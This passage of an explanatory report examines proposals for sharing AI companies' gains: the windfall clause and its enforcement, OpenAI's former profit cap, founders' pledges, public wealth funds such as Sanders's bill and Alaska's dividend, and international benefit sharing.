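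Stronger consequences also give companies more reason to look for an easy way to improve the figure. Banks favoured neighbourhoods that were already getting richer, multinationals moved staff to Ireland, and some South African companies invented shareholders. Similarly, under the pay gap laws, employers held back men's pay instead of raising women's.

This pattern is tentative, partly because some duties are much easier to study than others. Tax reporting has a revenue threshold and the mining rules started at different times, which gave researchers comparison groups. Hospitals all started reporting at once, and so did Brazilian companies. The absence of a measured effect in those two cases may reflect how the duty began rather than the lack of a consequence.

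Selective publication could make disclosure look more effective than it is. Suppose a disclosure law raises tax rates by 1 percentage point, and many teams study it with samples that give each estimate a standard error of 1 point. Only about one team in six would get an estimate above 2 points, roughly the threshold for statistical significance. If journals published only those results, the average published effect would be about 2.5 points, even if every study were honest and competent.

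Researchers may also change which results they emphasise before publication. An October 2019 draft by De Simone and Olbert (2019) reported that private tax reporting reduced companies' total employment growth relative to unaffected firms. The later version emphasised increases in investment and staff costs in European countries with favourable tax rules. Authors often improve their data and methods between drafts, so the change doesn't imply anything improper, but readers of the two versions would take away different main results. Campaign groups also select evidence by publicising the studies and company examples that support their case.

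The research on tax reporting is less worrying than the research on mining payments because it includes published null and mixed results, such as the Nessa study of US multinationals and the study that found no robust rise in banks' tax rates. The 12% rise in resource payments comes from a single study, so a second estimate with different data would be more useful than another audit of the same reports.

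## The windfall clause and other promises to share profit

Unlike the reporting duties described so far, a windfall clause would make a company give money away if its reported profits were high enough. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI developers sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become far larger than any company has earned before. The money could support people who lose their jobs to AI, or benefit humanity more widely. The researchers, based at the University of Oxford, offered the idea for discussion and were not very confident that firms should adopt it. OpenAI was among their funders.

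### Who signs, who receives and why a firm might agree

The windfall clause is a contract between a signatory and a distributor. The signatory is a firm that builds or uses AI capable of earning windfall profits. The distributor is an organisation that receives the money, spends it or passes it on, and can sue if the firm doesn't pay.

Signing is voluntary, so a firm needs a reason to do it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a signatory to win goodwill from customers and to find it easier to recruit researchers who care about the social effects of their work. They also think governments would be less likely to seize the signatory's assets or tax it heavily. These benefits would begin at signing, even though the payments might never come due. The evidence on recruitment includes a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor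 one, though other differences between the firms may explain part of that gap.

### The formula

The payment depends on a firm's annual pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rates work like income tax bands, so each applies only to the profit within its band. The researchers present the rates as an illustration. The last column converts the bands into 2026 dollars, using the world output of $126.3 trillion projected in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*.

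| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Band in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $126 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12.6 trillion |

The main example in the proposal is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2,412 billion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit. For any profit *P* between 1% and 10% of world output *Y*, the payment is:

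0.2*P* − 0.00191*Y*

The 1% band would raise little money. A company with a profit of $200 billion in 2026 would owe about $740 million, less than 0.4% of that profit. The band lets the firm and the distributor practise with small sums, and makes it harder for a firm that has already been paying to claim later that it never meant to be bound.

Anthropic would owe nothing under this formula. The stock market valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). But in the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Even if it had no costs, four such quarters would produce a profit of $68 billion, little more than half the level at which payments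 start. Its investors have already gained a great deal because they expect large future profits, but the formula does not include expected profits.

### Why the researchers judged it lawful

Directors of a US company must act in the company's interest, so a shareholder might sue over a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues examined the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Delaware courts rarely overrule a business decision, but they expect gifts to charity to be reasonable. They have used the federal limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide. Under the illustrative formula, the payment exceeds 10% of profit once profit passes about 1.9% of world output.

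The researchers argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the firm signs. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but that doesn't mean the board was wrong to grant them.

"The Windfall Clause" estimates the expected cost by supposing that a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060. It reduces the value of each payment by 10% for every year of delay and gets $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Dividing by 1.1 for each year, the standard way to apply a 10% discount rate, would give about $1.08 billion.

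The expected cost depends much more on the delay than on the method. If the same payments started after 10 years instead of 41, the researchers' approach would give an expected cost of $17 billion. If the chance of the windfall were also 10% instead of 1%, the cost would be $170 billion. The legal argument therefore weakens as large profits become more likely, and firms become less willing to sign, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues considered the project urgent.

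### Profit, market value or shares

A firm that wants to stay below a profit threshold can bring forward spending or book income in a later year. O'Keefe and colleagues think market value could be a better trigger, because managers can't easily push it down without upsetting shareholders. But a firm might then have to pay before it has made any profit.

If the same bands applied to market value, Anthropic would have owed about $109 billion after its first day of trading, more than a year and a half of revenue at its third-quarter rate. A 20% fall in the share price would have reduced the bill to about $39 billion. A clause based on market value would therefore need higher thresholds and a price averaged over many months. It should also charge only for new increases in value, or the firm would pay for the same increase every year.

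A firm could avoid the cash problem by promising to issue new shares to a charity once its profit or value reaches a set level. Existing shareholders would still bear the cost, because each of their shares would represent a smaller part of the company. A firm can instead hand over a stake at the start. Before it went public in 2004, Google said it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation, and it followed through in 2005.

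Another option is to cap what each investor can earn and give anything above the cap to charity. OpenAI had such a cap until 2025. The table compares the four designs.

| | Annual profit | Market value | Stake given at the start | Cap on investors' returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the charity gains | After very large profits | When investors expect large profits | Immediately | After investors have received the maximum |
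| Anthropic in November 2026 | Owes nothing | Owes about $109 billion with the same bands | A 1% stake would be worth $17.5 billion | Depends on each investor's cap |
| How a firm could avoid paying | Shift profit, spend more or sell the technology early | Stay private or split into smaller companies | Issue new shares cheaply to others | Renegotiate the cap |

### What a signatory would have to report

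A distributor can't claim money it doesn't know about. To check a profit-based clause, it would need:

- consolidated accounts, which combine the profits of the parent company and every company it controls, in all countries
- a list of affiliates that those accounts leave out or count only in part, such as sister companies and joint ventures, with the profits of each
- large one-off items that affect profit before tax
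- the estimate of world output that the firm used, with its source and date
- every sale or exclusive licence of important AI technology, with the buyer and the price
- the calculation of the payment, the date the firm paid it and who received it.

One-off items can greatly change a company's net profit or loss. Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, about 40 times its operating loss, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes. A similar charge could eliminate a payment in a year when the business itself did well, so the contract should specify how to treat it.

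The profit at which a firm starts paying also depends on how world output is measured. The $126.3 trillion figure uses market exchange rates. The IMF also publishes a figure that adjusts for price differences between countries, which is $222.8 trillion for 2026. A firm that used this figure would start paying at a profit of about $223 billion instead of $126 billion.

An auditor could check nearly everything on this list against records, unlike consumer surplus. Publishing the figures would help too, because the payer and the recipient may both prefer to keep quiet. In 1946 the mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which had made huge profits from Congolese uranium while the atomic bomb was being developed, offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare. The governor declined it to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

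### How a firm might avoid paying

Moving profit to low-tax countries would not reduce the payment if the clause used worldwide profit, bound the parent company and covered all its affiliates. Paying the profit out as dividends first would not avoid the payment either, because US companies must allow for their debts before they pay dividends.

It would be harder to stop a firm from selling its technology to a company that has not signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price counts as profit, so the firm would owe a share of that instead. They conclude that shareholders would lose if the firm sold the technology for less than its full value to the firm.

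This reply works only if the technology's value is already clear. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of earning $10 trillion in a single year and is otherwise worthless. A buyer that has not signed the clause might pay $1 trillion for it. At the 2026 thresholds, the seller would owe about $9 billion on the sale. If it kept the technology, it would have a 10% chance of owing $1.76 trillion, an expected payment of $176 billion. Selling early would spare its shareholders nearly all of that expected payment.

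A court might do little about such a sale. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, points out that courts usually value a loss at the date of the breach. If the large profits had not arrived by then, a judge might dismiss them as "remote speculation" and award little or nothing. A court can sometimes order a firm to keep its promise instead, but not if the distributor gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would force the firm to break a contract with a buyer who had acted in good faith. A firm about to earn a windfall might therefore break its promise and risk losing in court rather than pay.

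The post suggests several remedies. The distributor could give something in return for the promise. The two sides could agree on a panel of experts to value any loss, though the firm would want sceptics on it. The firm could promise a unique class of shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order delivery of something money can't replace. Regular disclosure would make a breach easier to prove.

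O'Keefe and colleagues are more optimistic about US law. They argue that a promise to a charity can be binding even if the charity gives nothing in return, and that shareholders would have only about three years after signing to challenge it. The contract is therefore more likely to be valid, but it may still not bring in enough money after an early sale. They also accept that a firm rich enough to owe these sums might influence the lawmakers and judges meant to enforce the contract. Giving the distributor an ownership stake or making the firm pay its legal fees would help only while courts can still enforce their orders.

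### Would the clause discourage investment?

The clause should have little effect on investment by a company far below the thresholds, because an unlikely payment decades away barely changes what the company is worth today. The effect could be large once a company has reached the 20% band. Suppose such a company considers a project that returns 16% a year before tax, and its investors require 10%. A 25% profit tax reduces the return to 12%, so the company goes ahead. If the clause also takes 20% of the pre-tax profit, the return falls to 8.8% and the company drops the project.

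O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a company this profitable has already produced enormous gains, so sharing them matters more than encouraging further innovation. Whether that is right depends on what the abandoned projects would have done, since a new medicine, for example, could be worth more to patients than the donations.

Investors might also prefer companies that have not signed, which would put the more public-spirited developers at a disadvantage. The researchers call this a valid concern and suggest that a signatory could offer new investors shares with a stronger claim on the profits than the distributor has. But if new shares are exempt from the clause, a company can weaken its promise by issuing more of them. With 80 old shares and 80 new ones, half the profit would fall outside the clause.

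The illustrative formula also does not account for tax. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that US companies can deduct only a limited amount of charitable giving from their taxable profit. If a government raised its profit tax to 55%, a company in the top band could owe $1.05 on each extra dollar it earned. Basing the clause on profit after tax would solve this.

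### When competing firms would sign

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses game theory to work out when rival developers would gain by signing such a clause. In its model, firms race to build an extremely powerful AI system. Each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety makes it slower. The fastest firm wins, and its level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would destroy everyone's gains.

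Let *e* be how bad a firm thinks it would be for a rival to win, where 0 means as good as winning the race itself and 1 means as bad as a disaster. If the leader's advantage over the next firm is Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With Δ = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, for example, the safety level is 0.4, which means a 40% chance of avoiding disaster.

Now suppose that the winner must give away a share *τ* of the prize. Let *d* be how bad the firms think it is for money to go to the chosen causes, on the same scale as *e*. Since winner and losers now end up closer together, the firms behave as if *e* had fallen to:

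*e* × (1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*)

If the firms pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.3, *e* falls from 0.5 to about 0.29 and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 68%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.58, because the much higher chance of avoiding disaster outweighs the part of the prize it gives up. The other firm's payoff doubles, from 0.20 to 0.41.

Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. In their typical case with two firms, the risk of disaster without a clause is 23%, and both firms gain from pledging the whole prize if *d* is no higher than about 0.4. With five firms, their formulas give a risk of 45% and a limit of about 0.67. That limit is above *e*, which is 0.5 in both cases, so the five firms might sign even if they would rather see a rival win than fund the chosen causes. Firms that signed before they knew who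 was ahead would usually still prefer to have the clause once they found out. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can be completely safe without the clause, and so gains nothing from it.

In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This prevents any firm from staying out and benefiting from the others' promises, but it also gives each firm a veto. Universal agreement would be hard to get because there are leading developers in both the United States and China. The model also assumes that firms trust the winner to pay, which is doubtful given the problems with enforcement.

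### Who controls the money

The model also assumes that all firms value the donations equally, whoever wins. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that this assumption would fail if the winner's managers chose the causes. A reader's comment on the post gives the example of a chief executive who owns 10% of a company. Without a clause, the executive receives 10% of the profits. If half the profits go to charity, the executive's share falls to 5%, but the executive also decides how to spend the donated half. Rivals who dislike the executive's politics would then have more reason to win, and might take greater risks.

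O'Keefe and colleagues outline bodies, separate from the company, that could distribute the money. One is a fund whose managers need each other's approval for grants and can't favour their own countries. Another is a trust with everyone in the world as an equal beneficiary. The $488 billion in the 2060 example, shared among 10 billion people through the trust, would give each about $49. The researchers also suggest giving an outside organisation the right to sue managers who misuse the money, because government officials often have little incentive to do so.

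When a commenter raised these designs, the critic replied that they knew of no signatory that had set up a legally binding trust. Until one exists, the managers would have wide freedom in designing it. Naming the beneficiaries in the original contract would remove much of that freedom.

### What happened to OpenAI's cap

OpenAI began as a non-profit and set up a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything beyond the investors' caps would go to the non-profit.

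In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It also appoints the company's directors. The foundation announced that it would spend an initial $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks.

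To see who gained from the change, suppose investors had put in $10 billion, with all returns capped at 100 times the investment. They would have received the first $1 trillion the company paid out. The table gives amounts in trillions of dollars and leaves out the foundation's possible extra shares.

| Total paid to owners | To the non-profit under the cap | To the non-profit with 26% |
|---|---|---|
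| 0.50 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 1.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.04 |

In this example, the foundation does better with its stake than it would under the cap unless the company pays out more than about $1.35 trillion, above which investors gain at the foundation's expense. The cap would have given the foundation the most in the extreme cases that the windfall clause was designed for, but OpenAI dropped the cap before it had paid out anything. The extra shares would make up some of the difference.

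A stake is easier for outsiders to check than a cap, since they only need to know how many shares the foundation holds and what each is worth. The foundation's percentage stake falls whenever the company issues shares to others. If the company issued 10% more shares, the foundation's 26% would become 23.6%. The foundation would lose money only if the company sold the new shares for less than they were worth.

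### Pledges by Anthropic's founders

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Employees have also pledged shares, and the company has promised to match their donations.

The founders' pledges depend on what their shares are worth, so they could bring in money long before the company owes anything under a windfall clause. A founder who owned 2% of a company worth $1.75 trillion would have $35 billion on paper and give away 80% of it, or $28 billion. If all seven founders owned 2% each, their pledges would cover about 11% of the company, and other shareholders would give up nothing.

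Whether a founder can back out depends on the form of the pledge. Entrepreneurs who join the charity Founders Pledge make a binding commitment to donate part of the proceeds when they sell their shares. The Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away more than half their wealth, isn't binding.

To check a pledge of 80%, an outsider would need to know when the founder's wealth is measured, the deadline for giving and what counts as a donation. Some donors put shares into a fund that they still advise, and a working charity may not receive anything for years. Now that Anthropic is listed, US rules require its directors and senior officers to report gifts of shares within two business days. A founder without such a post would have to report them only if he or she owned more than 10% of the company.

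### Sharing opportunity earlier

Under both the windfall clause and OpenAI's cap, a company would share money only after AI had made its owners extremely rich. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue that this may be too late. A company that earned more than 1% of world output might be powerful enough to ignore its promise or have it overturned, or governments might break it up before it grew that large. The clause would pay out nothing in either case. The Bell telephone system was broken up after its revenue peaked at about 0.4% of world output in the 1970s.

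Under the windfall clause, a company whose profits equal 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of world output, or about 18% of its profits. Huang and Manning understate the payment when they write that the company would donate about 1.81% of its profits.

In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning prefer predistribution, which means giving people skills, tools and property before large inequalities appear. As a precedent, they cite the GI Bill of 1944, which helped American veterans pay for education, homes and businesses. For AI, they propose training, better internet access, cheaper AI services in poorer countries and a basic allocation of computing power for everyone. They also want more people to own part of the AI companies, for example through employee share schemes or public wealth funds.

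If AI eventually does most paid work better than people can, training will not protect anyone's income for long, while shares in AI companies could still pay dividends. Huang and Manning accept that people may no longer work in such a world and say that people could own AI assets instead. The case for spreading ownership early is therefore stronger than the case for relying on skills. But early measures cost money before anyone knows how large the gains will be, whereas a windfall clause costs almost nothing unless the windfall arrives. Huang and Manning regard the two approaches as complementary.

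Predistribution would also need different reports. A windfall clause depends on the accounts of a few very large companies. To judge whether opportunity is spreading, a government would need to know how many people in each income group can use good AI tools and how many own shares in the companies that build them.

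## Public funds, dividends and sharing between countries

Huang and Manning want more people to own part of AI companies. A government could arrange this by holding shares on everyone's behalf. In 2026 OpenAI, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Donald Trump backed some version of this idea, while a South Korean official suggested paying citizens from tax revenue instead. Plans for sharing AI's gains between countries are less developed. The closest precedents cover genetic data and pandemic vaccines, and they have delivered little so far.

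### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI released a set of economic proposals on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). One is a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens, including those who own no shares. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, notes that the proposal leaves open where the fund's first money would come from. Until someone settles that, nobody can calculate what OpenAI or any other company would owe.

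Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has separately suggested that companies above a certain valuation give a fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. If the fund kept all these shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27 years. For a listed company, calculating the annual contribution requires only the share price.

A fund has good reason to invest beyond AI developers. Nordhaus found that innovators keep only a small part of what their inventions are worth. If that holds for AI, much of the profit may go to deployers, and a fund that held only developers' shares would miss it. But no fund can own the gains that customers receive. When the insurer in the earlier example cuts its premiums, a fund that holds its shares earns less.

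OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) is a non-binding proposal that calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By June the company had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to receive grants.

### Half the shares in the largest AI companies

Sanders introduced a much more detailed plan in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from large AI models, AI data centres, the chips and other equipment inside them, or advanced robots. Each company would issue new shares to a federal fund until the fund held half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so its existing owners would go from owning all of the company to owning half.

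Sanders describes this as a one-time tax, but the fund would also receive a new share for every share the company issued later, including those it gave to staff. This would stop the fund's stake from shrinking in the way the OpenAI Foundation's can. It would also make selling shares an expensive way to raise money. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, with half of it in the fund, and sells $10 billion of new shares. The company is then worth $110 billion and the fund's half is worth $55 billion, so half of the new money has in effect gone to the fund. The new investors hold $10 billion, which leaves the other private owners with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. A company that needed tens of billions of dollars for data centres would probably borrow instead.

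Sanders mainly argues that writers, scientists and ordinary people should share in the wealth AI creates because developers trained it on their collective work. LPE Project adds that the plan is highly redistributive and needs no taxpayers' money. Figures on share ownership support the claim that it is redistributive. Gardels writes that the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of all shares. If they own AI shares in the same proportion, the other nine-tenths would bear about $7 of every $100 the fund took from American shareholders and receive $90 of every $100 it paid out in equal dividends.

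The size of the dividend is less certain. Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value, after running costs. Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that this would provide more than $1,000 for everyone in America. That matches the arithmetic, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, shared among about 340 million people. But the bill also lets Congress spend the money on health care, education, housing and the environment, so it doesn't guarantee anyone a payment.

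It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The fund would start with only AI shares, and many fast-growing companies pay no dividends. At Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, half of the company would have been worth $875 billion and the 5% payout about $44 billion. To provide that through dividends, Anthropic would have to pay its private shareholders the same amount, for a total of about $88 billion, which is more than its entire annual revenue of $68 billion at the third-quarter rate.

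The fund could sell shares instead. The bill says payouts must not require sales, but it doesn't seem to forbid them. LPE Project argues that a fund with such a large stake could sell shares regularly without losing its influence. That would be true for a while, but if the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years. It would still be a powerful shareholder, though it could no longer block a decision on its own.

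Fortune (2026) asks what would happen if AI companies turned out to be unprofitable and their share prices fell. Sanders answers that the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would not have invested any money of its own, but if prices fell by 40%, a payment of $1,000 would become $600, and any public service that relied on the fund would have to find money elsewhere.

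BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) records that the bill went to committee on the day Sanders introduced it. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless the current Republican-controlled Congress passes it first.

### Alaska's dividend

Sanders cites the Alaska Permanent Fund as a precedent. Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its royalties from oil and other minerals into the fund, which invests them. The fund has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982. To receive it, a person must apply, have lived in Alaska for the whole previous calendar year and intend to stay. Children qualify too, but some people with criminal convictions do not.

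State law sets the dividend with a formula. If *I* is the fund's realised income over the last five years and *N* is the number of people who qualify, each person should receive:

0.105 × *I* / *N*

In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and politicians have set the amount each year since. According to the findings in Sanders's bill, residents received $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2022 figure included a one-off payment for energy costs.

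A large fund does not guarantee a large dividend. The summary of Sanders's bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, puts Alaska's fund at over $89 billion, which is about $120,000 for each resident. Sanders's fund would hold about $21,000 for each American. Yet Alaska's 2025 dividend was no higher than the one Sanders predicts, because the state spends most of what it draws from the fund on public services.

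Alaska handles falling markets better. It draws up to 5% of its fund's average value over five years, whereas Sanders's bill uses a one-year average. If prices fell by 40% and stayed down for a year, Sanders's payout would fall by 40% that year. A payout based on a five-year average would fall by only 8% at first, and further if prices did not recover. Alaska's fund also owns many kinds of investment, so trouble in one industry does less damage.

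Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu estimated the dividend's effect on employment by comparing Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before 1982. They found no effect on total employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. The dividend may have let some people work fewer hours while their spending created jobs for others. Brett Watson, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer used Anchorage police records and found that substance-abuse incidents rose 10% and property crime fell 8% in the four weeks after a payment.

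Matthew Berman found that the dividend reduced poverty among Indigenous people in rural Alaska. Official figures can understate this effect because the largest US household survey records income only for people aged 15 and over, so it misses what younger children receive. A parent with three young children could report one dividend when the household had received four. The state's payment records include the children's dividends but little about the household's other income, so researchers have to combine the two sources to measure how a dividend affects poverty.

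These findings apply to payments of one or two thousand dollars a year. They provide little evidence of how people would respond to a dividend large enough to live on.

### When the state owns the companies it regulates

Trump favours much smaller stakes than Sanders does, and would ask companies to give them voluntarily. In June 2026 he said that making the public partners in AI companies would be "a beautiful thing", and people in the discussions mentioned stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). In July Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% and wanted other developers to do the same, though the talks were at a very early stage. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would join.

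The Fulcrum estimates that 5% stakes in OpenAI and the other large AI companies would be worth around $800 billion. At the 5% annual payout in Sanders's bill, those stakes would pay each American about $118 a year.

Trump's advisers disagreed about who should benefit. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, new savings accounts for children. His plan would give nothing directly to adults, including those who had lost their jobs to AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) still treated the fund as an open question in late August.

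Critics worry that owning shares in AI companies would distort the government's judgement. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* argues that the state would have a reason to remove regulations, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI even where it is unsuitable. In its example, if the chip maker Nvidia doubled in value, so would the state's shares in it, so the fund's managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Axios makes a similar point about safety, saying that a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest in any decision about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

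This conflict of interest already exists to some extent, because the US government takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. A 5% stake would raise its interest in each extra dollar of taxable profit from 21 cents to about 25, and Sanders's proposed 50% stake would raise it to about 60. On this measure, a small stake changes little. But tax gives the government no reason to favour one company over another, because it can tax whichever company wins. If it owns shares in five established companies, it loses money when a sixth overtakes them.

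Some critics of Sanders's bill have the opposite worry. American Action Forum expects government representatives in the boardroom to slow innovation and deprive customers of new products. The bill tells these representatives to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment, even when this conflicts with the company's financial interests. If they follow these instructions, the government is less likely to promote AI uncritically, but the shares will probably be worth less and the dividend smaller.

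The Center Square reports warnings that companies would move abroad. The bill tries to prevent this by treating a relocated company as American if its former shareholders still own most of it, or if its managers and much of its business remain in the United States. The bill could not stop people from founding their next company in another country.

A company might also offer shares in return for protection. Zuckerman suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI made its offer days after Washington had delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model. The timing invites suspicion but doesn't prove a connection. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Altman had been discussing the idea with the administration for more than a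 year.

Governments can reduce these conflicts by keeping politicians away from the fund. The Hoover Institution describes how an independent board runs Canada's public pension fund and chooses its managers and investments. The $2 trillion Norwegian oil fund also has strong protections, but Norway's parliament still argues about which companies it should own. The fund invests only outside Norway. An American AI fund could take a similar approach by gradually selling its AI shares and buying a broad mix of investments. It would then have less reason to protect AI companies and would lose less if they failed, but it would also gain less if they did extremely well.

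### Paying citizens from taxes

South Korea's proposed "citizen dividend" would be funded by tax revenue rather than company ownership. In May 2026, Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, proposed returning part of the excess tax revenue from the AI boom to the public, according to The Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026). The revenue would come mainly from chip makers such as Samsung and SK Hynix. Kim argued that the whole nation had spent half a century building the industrial base behind their profits.

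Despite the name, the money might not have gone to every citizen. Seoulz lists five possible uses: support for young people's start-ups, a basic income for farming and fishing communities, grants for artists, better pensions, and training for work in the AI era. Each would need its own record of who benefited.

Kim proposed no new tax, but the stock market fell by 5.1% before partly recovering, possibly because investors feared that a windfall tax would follow. The president's office said Kim had been expressing a personal view, so the idea of a dividend has no official backing.

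The plan would also need a definition of "excess". Suppose the finance ministry expects 100 trillion won in corporate tax and receives 130 trillion. The excess is 30 trillion. If the companies earn the same the next year and the ministry has raised its forecast to 130 trillion, the excess is zero and the payments stop. To avoid this, the government would have to fix the baseline for several years. It would also have to decide how much of the extra tax came from AI, since the same companies sell chips for phones and cars.

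A tax on AI companies' profits would collect nothing from those that make a loss, even if many people use their products. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's April paper recommends corporate taxes on AI earnings and higher taxes on top earners' capital gains. The capital gains taxes would apply to early investors in a developer that had never made a profit, once they sold their shares.

Taxes on the use of AI would raise money sooner. The Commons' *What Is the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centres use, and a possible tax on tokens. The first could be calculated from electricity meters and the second from token counts. But neither energy use nor token counts measure who gains, and in Anthropic's data some well-paid work used very few tokens. Companies would also pass some of the tax on to their customers, who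 would then pay for part of their own dividend.

### Sharing AI's benefits between countries

All these proposals would pay the citizens of one country, although people everywhere supplied the text that trained the models. International benefit sharing means deliberately giving other countries access to AI or part of its gains. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) identifies three things that countries or companies could share: the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and money.

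Resources such as computing power, data and skilled staff could help a country develop its own AI, but each is of limited use without the others, and about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access. These resources are also the most sensitive to share. A country could use additional computing power to build weapons or compete with the countries that provided it, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips.

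Access is cheaper to provide. In January 2025 a paid ChatGPT account cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, more than a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. A developer could charge less there, although customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could also subsidise access. From January 2020 to September 2023, the US export bank approved nearly $8 million in financing to help other countries buy American AI. This kind of financing directs business to an American company and may leave the buyer in debt, so a report on benefit sharing should separate loans from gifts and name the companies that receive the money.

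Money is the most flexible option because recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. It could come from a windfall clause, larger foreign-aid budgets or an international fund that owned AI shares. Dennis and colleagues doubt that governments would be generous. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income.

The rule for dividing the money would matter as much as the total. Suppose a fund had $1 billion to share between India, with about 1.45 billion people, and Malawi, with about 21 million. If each country received half, the money would come to about $24 per Malawian and 34 cents per Indian. If every person received the same amount, each would get about 68 cents, and Malawi's total would be only $14 million. Dennis and colleagues leave open whether to divide money by country, by population or by need, and whether to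 send it to governments or directly to people. Direct payments can bypass a corrupt government, but they also let outsiders decide how to allocate resources inside another country.

Countries and companies have different reasons to share AI, and the reason affects what they should report. One aim is economic growth in poorer countries, which would appear in incomes and public services. Another is to let those countries make their own decisions about AI. A third is to strengthen alliances or win support for safety rules. A subsidised American chatbot might serve the first and third aims while making the recipient more dependent on the United States. User counts, like the country figures in Anthropic's index, would not show that dependence.

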